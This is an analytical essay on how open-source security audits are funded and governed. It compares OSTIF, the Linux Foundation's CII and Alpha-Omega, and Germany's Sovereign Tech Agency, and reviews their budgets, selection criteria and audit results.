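CNCF has paid for some of OSTIF's audits. OSTIF arranged two audits of Flux, a tool that keeps Kubernetes systems in step with their written configuration. ADA Logics did the first in 2021, and Trail of Bits did the second in 2023, after Flux had graduated. Trail of Bits reported ten findings, including one that could let an attacker write files outside the permitted directory. OSTIF (2024) presents Flux as a case study in how well audits work, because the second team found that Flux's security had improved. That is encouraging, but a different firm did the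 second audit, and Flux's developers might have improved the code without the first one.

Other repeat audits have examined code that earlier ones did not. When Quarkslab audited Notary, a project that OSTIF's *2024 Independent Security Audit Impact Report* (2024) uses as a case study, it focused on new features. In a more recent audit of Kubernetes, the firm Shielder examined popular components outside the core. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since auditors are most likely to find problems in new and unexamined code. But when audits cover different code, comparing their numbers of findings is a poor way to judge whether a project is getting safer.

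### Who chooses, and who comes back

Montazery said at FOSDEM that funders "typically dictate" which projects OSTIF audits. Companies tend to pay for audits of software they use, and foundations for audits of software they host, so projects that matter to everyone but have no particular owner may go unfunded. Montazery gave the example of XZ, a little-known compression tool in which an attacker planted a back door that was discovered in 2024.

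He replied that OSTIF has recently gained some freedom to propose projects after its own analysis, and that he hopes it will one day have a discretionary fund for cases like XZ. He also thinks people spend too long debating which projects to audit, when they could agree on a few and start. He said that every project OSTIF has audited, from one-person libraries to Git, has benefited. So much important code remains unaudited that almost any reasonable choice does some good, but that doesn't mean the funders' choices do the most good. A discretionary fund, which OSTIF does not yet have, would be a better answer.

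A harder problem is that OSTIF needs its funders to return. OSTIF puts the Linux Foundation's funding, including CNCF's, at about $500,000 a year. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for about $777,000 of audits in 2023 and 2024. Together, these two funders provided roughly half of OSTIF's income in those years. OSTIF describes itself both as a neutral third party and as "answering to the needs of the funder", and the two may conflict. A foundation that hosts a project would prefer not to have an audit report that the project's code is in a terrible state. OSTIF mediates disputes over severity, and a mediator could easily lean, without noticing, towards a client who might commission many more audits. The audit firms have a similar interest in pleasing OSTIF, since it can bring them repeat work. Quarkslab, for example, has worked with OSTIF since its early days.

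In reply, OSTIF points out that it has no ties to funders beyond the projects they sponsor, makes no profit from the results, and publishes every report in full so that others can criticise it. Publication is a safeguard because a firm that graded a dangerous flaw as low would risk its reputation if somebody noticed. But readers see only the version that all parties agreed on. If OSTIF also published the auditors' original grades whenever mediation changed them, outsiders could judge whether its mediation is biased.

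OSTIF's own governance is weaker than one would expect from an organisation whose business is independent review. Its 2025 tax filing lists four voting board members, none of them independent, and reports no conflict-of-interest policy and no independently audited accounts. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and small charities often lack these things. But with an income of $2.7 million, OSTIF could afford an independent audit of its accounts, which would make its claim to neutrality easier to believe.

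Critics can also object that most of OSTIF's audits are one-off. Its funders pay for audits of particular projects, and few commit to paying again after the code has changed. OSTIF answers that its auditors leave behind fuzzers and other tools that keep testing new code, and that projects with several audits tend to have less severe findings in the later ones. The tools help if somebody runs them and acts on what they find. The milder findings in later audits are weaker evidence, because projects that get a second audit often have attentive maintainers and a generous sponsor, and would probably have improved anyway. The continuous audits that OSTIF wants would need money that isn't tied to a particular project.

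### Mozilla and the Open Technology Fund

Other organisations have paid for audits from their own budgets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched its Secure Open Source fund in 2016 with $500,000. The fund hired security firms and worked with maintainers on the fixes. It also paid to have the fixes checked, which not every OSTIF contract includes. Its first three audits found 43 bugs. But the fund depended on one company's priorities, and Mozilla later stopped taking applications.

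The Open Technology Fund, which had donated auditors' time to the TrueCrypt campaign, had an income of $50.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Technology Fund*. That is about thirty times OSTIF's income, though the fund pays for more than audits. The US government finances it to support tools that help people get around censorship and surveillance. It therefore judges a project by the danger the project's users face, so a messaging app with a few thousand users in a police state may matter more to it than a library on a billion phones. Relying on a single government proved risky in March 2025, when the agency that funds it cancelled the grant and the fund had to go to court.

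With ten funders, OSTIF could more easily survive losing any one of them, but it still has little money in reserve. At the end of 2024 it held $62,284, enough for about twelve days at that year's rate of spending. A year later it held $419,785, or about nine weeks' worth, and some of that may already have been promised to auditors.

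## The industry fund: from the Core Infrastructure Initiative to Alpha-Omega

OSTIF has to find a sponsor for each audit. Since 2014, large technology companies have also pooled money for open-source security at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, and decided together how to spend it. Their first fund was the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII). Its successor, Alpha-Omega, also pays for audits, but most of its money goes to people who work on security inside open-source projects.

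### Twenty companies

The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) in April 2014, within weeks of Heartbleed. The foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years. eWeek reported that every company that paid would get a seat on the steering committee. By October CII had twenty members, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Huawei, according to the Linux Foundation's *CII aims to extend funding to other, critical and underfunded projects* (2014). If all twenty had paid in full, the total would have been $6 million. Kerner (2015) put the commitments at roughly $5.5 million.

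This partly solved the public-good problem, because a few rich companies paid far more than an equal share and everyone else benefited for nothing.

In its first round, CII paid for two full-time developers at OpenSSL. It also supported OpenSSH, which is used to log in to remote computers, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced at the same time that OCAP, the nonprofit behind the TrueCrypt audit, would audit OpenSSL. OCAP's co-founder, Matthew Green, sat on the board that advised CII on which projects to fund. Few other people had organised an audit of open-source code by then, so he was a natural choice as an adviser, but his own organisation received one of the first grants.

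Later the Linux Foundation announced funding for the researcher Hanno Böck's Fuzzing Project and for Reproducible Builds, which helps users check that a ready-made program matches its published source code, as TrueCrypt's users had badly wanted to do.

CII also looked for neglected projects before they caused trouble. Its first census, which David Wheeler helped write in 2015, gave a program more risk points if it was exposed to the network, had a history of vulnerabilities, or had few recent contributors.

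In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged CII into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It had 117 member organisations in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026). It works mostly on shared tools, training and standards, while the larger grants now come from Alpha-Omega.

### Alpha and Omega

According to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, Google and Microsoft founded the fund with $5 million in February 2022. AWS became its third regular funder. Under the Alpha plan, the fund would give a few critical projects individual help, such as threat models and code audits. Under the Omega plan, it would run automated tools over at least 10,000 widely used projects and pass on the findings.

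Omega achieved little at first. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares its early efforts to sending boats out to the Pacific Garbage Patch. According to the report, the firm OpenRefactory analysed more than 9,000 packages for the fund in 2024 and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them serious. Maintainers of smaller projects made clear that they did not want "even more work".

Alpha-Omega then tried to "clean one beach" by concentrating on a single project and its dependencies. It chose Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs, and looked at all 719 projects in Airflow's dependency graph. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of them to approach directly. The fund saw the most progress where Airflow's maintainers and those of the other project got to know each other, but building such relationships is hard to automate for 10,000 projects.

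### Who decides

Alpha-Omega is a directed fund, a pool of money inside the Linux Foundation with its own purpose and decision-makers. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for another directed fund, the Confidential Computing Consortium, shows how these funds generally work. Each raises money and spends it on projects in a particular field, under a charter that its governing board can amend.

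At the start of 2025, four people led Alpha-Omega: Michael Scovetta of Microsoft, Bob Callaway of Google, Henri Yandell of AWS, and Michael Winser, who had co-founded the fund while at Google and now worked independently. Up to then, all their significant decisions had been unanimous. Alpha-Omega (2024) calls efficient decision-making a hallmark of its success, and four people can agree faster than CII's committee of twenty. But none of the four was responsible for representing software that the three companies don't use.

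Projects apply in the first month of each quarter. In the second month, they write a plan of work with a member of Alpha-Omega's team, and in the third the fund decides and pays, according to Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply*. Applicants need a recognised open-source licence and must explain why their project is critical. The agreements contain few deadlines or fixed targets. Instead, recipients publish monthly reports and know that any further grant depends on progress. This spares volunteers a lot of paperwork but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a grant has failed.

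### Scoring criticality

To choose projects for Alpha, Alpha-Omega lists three aids: expert opinion, a census of widely used software by researchers at Harvard, and OpenSSF's Criticality Score. The score turns public data about a project into a number between 0 and 1. In the original formula, by the programmer Rob Pike, each measure S has a weight w and a ceiling T:

score = sum of [ w × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ] ÷ sum of the weights

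Because of the logarithm, growing from 10 contributors to 100 raises the score about as much as growing from 100 to 1,000. A project gets no extra credit above the ceiling. The time since the last update has a negative weight, so a project loses points the longer it goes without an update.

The table scores two invented projects, a quiet compression library and a busy web framework. Each cell gives the project's figure, then the points for that figure.

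| Measure | Weight | Ceiling | Library | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 180: 1.00 | 60: 0.86 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0: 0.00 | 0: 0.00 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 20: 0.71 | 500: 1.46 |
| Organisations they work for | 1 | 10 | 1: 0.29 | 10: 1.00 |
| Code changes per week | 1 | 1,000 | 2: 0.16 | 50: 0.57 |
| Releases in a year | 0.5 | 26 | 3: 0.21 | 26: 0.50 |
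| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 10: 0.14 | 500: 0.36 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 15: 0.16 | 800: 0.39 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 1: 0.25 | 5: 0.65 |
| Dependent projects | 2 | 500,000 | 5,000: 1.30 | 500: 0.95 |
| Total | 8.5 | | 4.22 | 6.74 |
| **Score** | | | **0.50** | **0.79** |

Ten times as many projects depend on the library as on the framework, but the framework scores much higher because more people work on it. Even if the library's dependents rose to 50,000, it would score only 0.54. Most of the formula measures how busy a project is, so a library with one overworked maintainer gets a low score for some of the same reasons that make it dangerous. CII's first census, by contrast, treated a shortage of contributors as a warning sign.

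Alpha-Omega does not follow the score closely. In its 2024 report, the fund doubts that anyone can measure criticality finely and declines to rank Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, against the programming language Python, since both are obviously critical. Among critical projects, it prefers those that are "shovel-ready", with an organisation that can hire the right person and start soon. This rule is sensible for a fund with hardly any staff, but it favours foundations that already have managers and a payroll. Under it, the fund would probably have passed over XZ, the compression tool with the back door.

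### The money

| Year | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over $2.8 million | 8 organisations |
| 2024 | $4.5 million | 15 organisations |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 projects |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are not quite comparable, because Alpha-Omega began counting grants in the year recipients use the money instead of the year it pays them. An Alpha-Omega summary on OpenSSF's website puts the 2024 total at nearly $6 million, perhaps by the old method. The running totals are also hard to reconcile. Alpha-Omega had granted nearly $8.6 million by the end of 2024, and the $5.8 million for 2025 would bring that to about $14.4 million, but in March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) put the total at over $20 million. Some of the difference may be money the fund has promised but recipients have not yet spent.

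Only $626,500 of the 2024 grants, or 14%, went to audits and the resulting fixes. The rest went to security staff (63%), experiments (9%), and package repositories (15%), from which programmers download ready-made components.

The audits nevertheless found serious flaws. The FreeBSD Foundation used a $137,500 grant to commission a review of its development procedures and an audit of two parts of the FreeBSD operating system. The auditing firm, Synacktiv, found critical flaws in the part that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. An attacker inside a virtual machine could have used these flaws to take control of the physical machine. Trail of Bits audited RubyGems.org, the package repository for the programming language Ruby, and reported 33 issues, including one of high severity and seven of medium severity.

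For 2025, OpenSSF credits Alpha-Omega with over 60 "security audits and engagements", a phrase that leaves the number of audits unclear. OpenSSF also counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed and five fuzzing frameworks set up, but these figures may include work it funded separately.

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage together. The companies said the money would help maintainers cope with the surge of vulnerability reports from AI tools. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google DeepMind belongs to the same group as Google, so the seven donors represent five corporate groups. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, which is consistent with an equal split among the five groups.

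### Engineers in residence

In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began placing Security Engineers in Residence, or SEIRs, in open-source organisations. There are now 26 of them in 11 "ecosystems", according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. Most are programming languages with their shared packages, such as Rust, PHP and Ruby, but the list also includes the Linux kernel and OSTIF. The host organisation contracts the engineer, and Alpha-Omega funds the contract with a grant. The first contracts ran for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six.

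The resident engineers check incoming reports, explain the real ones to maintainers and help write the fixes. They also search for flaws, often with AI, and confirm what they find before reporting it to a maintainer. Alpha-Omega describes the role as "not an audit or enforcement function". Unlike auditors, resident engineers don't need an agreed scope, independence or a written report, and they are still there when the next version comes out. The arrangement resembles OpenBSD's in-house team more than the services OSTIF's clients buy.

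The change came because AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still have to check and fix them. If maintainers already have hundreds of unread reports, another audit may only lengthen the queue.

Alpha-Omega had been moving this way for years. In 2024 its funding let the Python Software Foundation employ Seth Larson full-time on security, and he reviewed and tightened the whole process for releasing new versions of Python. The fund still supports audits. In autumn 2026 it announced the results of several, including Quarkslab's audit of the encryption library Mbed-TLS and an audit of vLLM, a program for running AI models.

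Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings in six months. It extrapolated this figure from the engineers' answers to surveys that each covered two weeks, and it says nobody has audited the totals. The projection is about 11 findings per engineer per week, which is believable. But a false alarm dismissed in five minutes counts the same as a flaw that took a month to fix. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts two of the engineers, says it will never judge them by "vulnerability counts for their own sake".

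#### Drupal

Drupal is a system for building websites, and volunteers handle its security. Drupal doesn't let engineers approve their own fixes, so a single full-time engineer would have produced findings faster than the volunteers could review them. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the project therefore divided its grant among several part-time people. One writes fixes, two members of the existing security team review them, and another looks after the servers that distribute the software. Within six weeks they had resolved ten security issues, two more than the minimum they had promised for six months.

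Drupal published 256 security advisories (public notices about a flaw and its fix) from June to October 2026, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months (Farriss, 2026, *256 Advisories in Five Months*). The monthly number rose from about 8 early in the year to 106 in October.

It is hard to say how much of this the grant achieved. Farriss credits the funded team with contributing to more than ten advisories and other published vulnerability records in its first six weeks, but outsiders had reported some of the flaws. Vulnerability records were also rising worldwide, and by 29 October the total for 2026 was 125% higher than at the same point in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. But Drupal's increase was much steeper, and the volunteers would have had trouble publishing so many advisories without paid reviewers.

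The money has also moved the bottleneck to the work that remains after somebody has written a fix. Jason (2026) reports in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* that Drupal's core maintainers have to prepare, test and package each fix separately for every version they support. They estimate that six advisories across seven versions could require up to 86 sets of changes.

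#### Erlang

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation supports Erlang and Elixir, two related programming languages used in telephone networks and messaging services. Janowski (2026), in *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats*, reports that the number of CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, rose from one in January to 80 in August. The increase began before the grant, when two community members tried out AI tools in April and kept finding flaws. Because the foundation issues its own CVEs, the number reflects how hard its people are looking and how fast they can do the paperwork, and the rise doesn't mean that the code has become 80 times more dangerous.

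By September, the foundation's engineers had scanned 100 of the 1,000 most-used packages, along with the languages' core software. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third were ordinary bugs and a third were worthless. Nearly half the projects had at least one vulnerability. The work, done by the equivalent of 1.3 full-time people, had led to more than 200 CVEs.

These results cast doubt on Alpha-Omega's conclusion from its 2024 scans that open-source projects are "remarkably secure". OpenRefactory had reported 75 bugs in more than 9,000 packages. The two searches covered different software and used different methods, so their rates are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the older tools had missed many bugs.

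#### V-LAT

OSTIF used its grant to form a team called V-LAT, named after a type of firefighting plane. Three senior and three intermediate researchers work full-time on projects that lack support, according to Woeste's *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*. They confirm each reported flaw, check that the project is meant to protect against it, and review the fix. When Woeste wrote, the team had a backlog of about 450 reports, or about 75 per researcher. We can't tell whether the team is catching up without knowing how many reports it clears each week.

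V-LAT partly fills the gap left by Alpha-Omega's preference for organisations that are ready to start work immediately. A maintainer without a foundation's backing can't host a resident engineer but can accept help from OSTIF's researchers.

### The payers' interests

AWS, Google and Microsoft pay for Alpha-Omega, help to run it and build their own products on the software it supports. To a large extent they are buying maintenance for themselves and calling it a public service, but a fix in Python reaches everyone who installs the update, including competitors that paid nothing. People lose out if they depend on software that matters little to these companies, such as an encryption tool for dissidents.

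Some of the money also goes to the Linux Foundation's own projects, such as Linux and Node.js, which have both received grants and resident engineers. But excluding them from a fund for critical software would be strange, and most of the organisations in the 2024 report, including the Python, Rust, Eclipse and FreeBSD foundations, are independent of the Linux Foundation. Winser's position is more awkward because he is also an adviser to the Eclipse Foundation, which has received grants since the fund's first year. The annual report discloses this but mentions no rule about when a member of the leadership team should stay out of a decision.

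With the 2026 pledge, companies that sell AI models began paying to handle a flood of security reports that such models had helped cause. AWS noted in its announcement that one of Anthropic's models had found over 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, welcomed the help with triage but warned in the Linux Foundation's press release that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem.

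The companies can reply that defenders need these models too, because attackers will use them anyway. Drupal's team used AI tools from Anthropic, which came with its grant, to find several flaws. Including such tools in a grant also draws volunteers towards a sponsor's product, but they don't have to use it for everything. To sort about 40,000 old security emails, Drupal's team runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines to keep the emails private.

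Alpha-Omega could answer some of these doubts by being more open about its choices. In its 2024 report, it promised a public meeting every month, but the notes on OpenSSF's shared page record only one after February 2024. That meeting took place in September 2025, and nobody from Alpha-Omega is on the attendance list. Other meetings may have taken place without notes. The recipients' monthly reports are more useful, but they cover only the projects the fund chose. A list of the applications it turned down, with reasons, would show what the companies decline to fund.

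Recipients with other sources of money depend less on what the companies want. Alpha-Omega aimed for a third of the organisations it supports to have another funder for security by the end of 2025. The Rust and Eclipse foundations had put security into their annual budgets by early 2024. Smaller communities may find this harder. Janowski warned Erlang's users in September 2026 that the grant would last only a few months and that they would have to pay for the work themselves.

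## The Sovereign Tech Agency: audits bought by a government

The German government has paid for work on open-source software since 2022, through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. Paying with taxes solves part of the public-good problem, because a German company that uses a library can't decline to contribute. The agency also doesn't have to persuade sponsors that a project matters to their business. But it depends on politicians for its budget and has to follow public procurement rules.

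### A company owned by a company

The agency is a GmbH, a German limited company, with an office in Berlin and two managing directors, Adriana Groh and Luisa von Beust. Its only shareholder is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which is also a GmbH. The agency began in September 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, a project inside SPRIND with four employees. In November 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency (2024) announced that the fund would move into a company of its own and gain more independence. By then it had funded 60 projects, according to heise online's *More than funding*.

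The economics ministry financed the agency until the digital ministry took over in 2025. The ministry pays SPRIND, which subcontracts the work to the agency and passes on the money. The current contract runs until the end of 2027. The agency's articles of August 2024 provide for a supervisory board. In April 2026, the directors still described it as a planned board in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, the financial auditors' report on its 2024 accounts.

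The fund had about €1.3 million for the last quarter of 2022 and €11.5 million for 2023, according to the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023). Its later budgets are harder to trace. In June 2026, the latest accounts linked from the agency's entry in parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), were for 2024. They show revenue of €788,455, which is a poor guide to a normal year because the fund's staff joined the agency only on 1 November. Financial auditors approved the accounts without reservations, but signed their report sixteen months after the year had ended. OSTIF's accounts have no such check. The digital ministry's whole budget for 2026 is about €4.47 billion, according to heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026* (2025). The fund's 2023 budget would be about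 0.26 per cent of that.

### Six criteria and one library

Developers can apply to the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the agency's main programme, for contracts worth more than €50,000. Staff check the basic requirements, such as an open-source licence, and then judge the application against six published criteria. A programme manager works out the details with the applicants, and the agency consults outside experts before making the final selection. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* describes no role for the ministry in this process. Work starts about six months after the application.

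Logback, a library that Java programs use to record what happens while they run, shows how the criteria work. The agency funded it, and Ruohonen and colleagues reproduce part of the agency's description. The right-hand column applies the criteria to what is publicly known and is not the agency's assessment.

| Criterion | What the agency asks | Logback |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Do many other technologies use it? | Yes, on billions of servers, computers and phones |
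| Relevance | Do important sectors, such as health care or energy, rely on it? | Very probably, since Java programs run in all of them |
| Vulnerability | Does important work go undone for lack of money or people? | The applicants would have to show this |
| Public interest | Would society benefit from the funding? | Yes, because administrators use logs to notice failures and attacks |
| Activities | Is the planned work useful, and realistic for its price? | Depends on the plan |
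| Expertise | Do the applicants belong to the project or have its support? | Easy for a maintainer, harder for an outside firm |

Log4Shell strengthens the case for public interest. This flaw in Log4j, another Java logging library, became public in December 2021, and the agency still cites it as proof of how fragile such components can be.

The agency's "vulnerability" criterion refers to a shortage of support, not flaws in the code, so an overworked maintainer counts in favor of funding. This corrects the main weakness of OpenSSF's Criticality Score, which takes points off a library for having few contributors.

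The agency publishes no weights or scores, so outsiders can't check why it chose one project over another. It has a fair reason for avoiding simple measures of use. Open-source programs seldom send usage data to their developers, and a single download may end up in every copy of a phone's operating system. But relying on judgement leads to decisions that are hard to defend with the published criteria. Ruohonen and colleagues question a €450,000 grant to improve the documentation of p5.js, a JavaScript library, because they doubt that the library is critical by the agency's own definition.

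### The Resilience programme

The fund mainly pays for development. Most of the agency's audits belong to a separate programme, which has three parts according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience*. In the first, programmers from Neighbourhoodie Software help projects fix known problems, improve documentation and tidy up code that has become hard to maintain. In the second, the platform YesWeHack runs bug bounties and checks the reports before maintainers deal with them. The third part is audits, which the agency arranged through OSTIF.

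The agency's bounty programme is unusual because it pays the project as well as the finder when an outsider reports a flaw and the project fixes it. This "fix bounty" partly addresses the complaint that security programmes reward people for giving volunteers more work.

The agency offers the three services together because it thinks a project with a long backlog can't make good use of new findings. Clearing the simple bugs first gives maintainers time for serious reports and lets researchers concentrate on flaws that are harder to find. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) cites research that supports this order, which found that bug bounties help mature projects but can overwhelm those that lack basic security practices. Sharratt works for the agency, so the paper isn't an outside endorsement.

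Projects apply for the services they want, so the agency chooses only from those that apply. Projects that qualify join a waiting list, and their wait depends on the capacity available for each service.

### The tender of 2026

In February 2026 the agency invited bids, due by 13 March, for a framework agreement on audits, a contract that fixes prices and terms for orders the buyer may place later. The agreement lasts a year, and the agency can extend it three times by a year each. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Framework Agreement Software Security* (2026) required bidders to have earned an average of at least €500,000 a year from security audits over three years, and to name at least three audits of open-source projects since 2023. A second lot covered how securely projects develop and release their software.

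The Sovereign Tech Agency received nine bids for the audits. It based 40% of each bid's score on price, measured by the hourly rate, and 60% on quality, judged from a description of the bidder's team and a sample audit. The agency's *Framework Agreement Software Security* award notice lists three winners, whose contracts date from July 2026: ADA Logics in London, which has done several audits for OSTIF; EY Consulting in Berlin, part of the accounting group EY; and mgm security partners in Munich.

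Suppose the agency has a library audited in autumn 2026, and a year later its maintainers rewrite the part that reads data from the network. If each audit needed its own grant, somebody would have to apply, wait about six months and negotiate a contract before anyone looked at the new code. Under the framework, the agency can order a second audit at the agreed rate without another competition. This makes repeat audits easy to arrange, which is the main reason a framework is closer to regular auditing than single grants are.

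The notices contain no timetable for repeat audits, so the agency still has to decide to order them. It may spend up to €3.125 million under the framework. Spread evenly over four years, the full amount would be about €780,000 a year, enough for around a dozen audits at the average price of OSTIF's 2024 audits. With all three extensions, the framework would last until July 2030, but the ministry's contract with the agency ends in December 2027.

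The framework also limits the agency to three auditing firms, whereas OSTIF can look for a firm that knows the kind of code in question. OSTIF isn't one of the three, so unless the agency hires it separately, someone else will have to take over setting the scope and mediating disputes. Mediation was needed in the 2024 audits because, OSTIF reported, auditors and maintainers disagreed over findings about supply-chain security, meaning the safety of the tools and outside components a project relies on.

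A second set of framework agreements, in four lots, covers direct contributions, which the Sovereign Tech Agency says include code changes and support for maintainers. These agreements can also run for four years. By using both sets, the agency could pay one firm to find flaws and another to help fix them. Few other funders can do this without a new grant for each step.

### What the audits found

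In February 2026 OSTIF published the results of the audits it had managed for the agency in 2024 and 2025. They cost $642,000 and produced 66 findings with security impact:

| Severity | Findings | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 6 | 100% |
| Medium | 21 | 100% |
| Low or informational | 39 | 95% |

About two findings, both minor, therefore remained unfixed. Three of the nine engagements, on curl, LLVM and parts of the Java library Jackson, also appear in OSTIF's report for 2024, so adding up the costs in the two reports would count some of the money twice.

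Three of the six most serious findings were in conda-forge, which distributes scientific software. The other three were in the web framework Ruby on Rails, the web server library GNU libmicrohttpd2 and Logback, with one in each. The auditors of curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, reported only two findings, both informational.

The engagement on LLVM, a set of tools that turn source code into working programs, was unusual for an audit. The auditors repaired LLVM's automatic fuzzing, which had broken down, and extended it from 1.1 million lines of code to 2.4 million. They also fixed eleven security problems that the fuzzers had already reported, eight of them involving memory corruption. The medium findings that OSTIF lists for individual projects add up to 21 only if these eight are included. If so, more than a third of the medium findings were flaws that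 fuzzers had found earlier and nobody had dealt with. Fixing them probably helped LLVM's users more than a list of new flaws would have.

The agency has also paid for an audit of the programming language PHP.

#### PyPI

Python programmers download packages of ready-made code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which runs on a program called Warehouse. Anyone who gains control of a popular package there can send malicious code to everyone who installs it. Trail of Bits' *PyPI Warehouse* (2026) describes the firm's review for the agency in April 2026, which involved six weeks of effort. The firm reported 14 issues: two of high severity, one medium, seven low and four informational.

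Both high-severity issues concerned organisation accounts, which let a company or group manage its packages together. In the first, Warehouse didn't check whether a member who invited a new owner was allowed to manage the organisation. An ordinary member, or a thief with that member's password, could have invited an accomplice as an owner. In the second, Warehouse kept some links between an organisation and a package after the package had been removed or transferred, so people in the old organisation might have kept powers over a package that now belonged to somebody else.

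The medium-severity issue concerned automatic publishing. A service that builds a package can prove its identity to PyPI with a short-lived signed token. Warehouse stores each token's number so that nobody can use the token twice. It also accepts tokens for a moment after they expire, because computers' clocks may differ slightly, but it deleted the numbers before that moment was over. For example, if a token expired at noon and Warehouse accepted it for another thirty seconds but deleted its number after ten, someone with a stolen copy would have twenty seconds to use it again.

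The low-severity issues included one that let any logged-in user delete other people's access tokens. None of these flaws would normally make Warehouse crash, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would have missed them. Finding them requires someone to consider who should be allowed to perform each action.

### A study of 68 grants

Ruohonen and colleagues compared the agency's choices with OpenSSF's. In November 2024 they collected every grant listed on the two organizations' websites, 44 from the agency and 24 from OpenSSF through Alpha-Omega. One author assigned each grant up to three themes based on its short published description. The other two checked the results case by case and could propose changes, and the first author settled any disagreements. They didn't measure how often they agreed.

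| Theme | Agency (44 grants) | OpenSSF (24 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 3 | 11 |
| Supply-chain security | 16 | 17 |
| Cryptography | 9 | 0 |
| Network security | 8 | 0 |
| Keeping the project going, as a reason for the grant | 18 | 1 |

Audits were a theme in 7% of the agency's grants and 46% of OpenSSF's. This fits the agency's preference for development work, but the count of three grants understates how much auditing it funded. OSTIF's report for 2024 alone lists seven projects whose audits the agency helped to pay for. The descriptions probably left out most of what the Resilience programme was doing. The paper also contains an error in its amounts. It gives the average grant as just under €4,000 but calculates that this would employ six engineers for a year, which would take €360,000 on its own figures.

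The paper's main criticism is that neither OpenSSF nor the agency properly evaluates what its grants achieve. OpenSSF admitted that its own evaluation was "largely anecdotal", and the paper reports finding nothing on the agency's website about checking projects after their funding ended.

The Sovereign Tech Agency published an evaluation of its first nine projects in 2023, based on interviews with people from six of them. They described how they had spent the money and what the process was like. One project had used the funding to set up a team that could respond to emergencies around the clock. But the interviews couldn't establish whether the software had become safer. Osborne and colleagues concede that the effects of public funding are poorly understood and that there is no agreed way to measure them. They mention a moderate correlation between funding and good security practices among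 popular Python and JavaScript packages, though well-run projects may be better at attracting money.

The agency could gather some evidence on whether re-audits are worth their price. After two years, it could send auditors back to a randomly chosen half of the projects on its list and compare later vulnerabilities in the two halves. The number of projects would be small, but the framework agreement makes the experiment fairly easy to run.

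### For and against public money

The best argument for public money is that it doesn't depend on companies that sell software. AWS, Google and Microsoft run Alpha-Omega and have little reason to pay for code they don't use. The agency gave grants to several projects that implement OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting email and signing software. In the study, nine of the agency's grants and none of OpenSSF's concerned cryptography, although one OpenSSF grant went to OpenSSL. The agency's first recipients also said in interviews that companies usually paid for particular features, whereas the public money let them work on their software's internal structure.

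The agency is independent of companies but relies on political support. After parliament failed to pass a budget for 2025 before that year's election, the agency warned applicants that decisions could take several months longer. Its directors expect the ministry to renew the contract after 2027 with moderately more money, but acknowledge that this depends heavily on political will. In 2025 the agency spent between €140,000 and €150,000 on lobbying, about the price of two audits, mainly to explain its work to ministries and members of parliament. In *Kein Moos für Open Source*, Menhard (2026) reports that experts see the government neglecting its promises on open source in the draft budget for 2027, and argues that enthusiasm for AI has distracted it. A cut would especially harm repeat audits, which are easy to postpone because nothing visibly goes wrong at first.

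None of the first nine projects could charge its usual commercial rate, and some accepted 30% less. Public money also brings paperwork, and one participant said that "time sheets are definitely a pain". A volunteer with a small library might reasonably decide that the funding isn't worth the trouble.

National priorities have done less harm than one might expect. The agency's purpose is to strengthen digital sovereignty, the ability to use technology without depending too much on foreign suppliers. Its first contracts went to people and organisations in Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, although a government could easily take that purpose to mean supporting German software. The 2023 evaluation argued against geographical limits because critical software comes from everywhere. In December 2026 the agency commissioned another €464,160 of work on FreeBSD,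 according to the American foundation that supports the system (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). The money is for development to help FreeBSD handle large companies' workloads, which has as much to do with industrial policy as with security.

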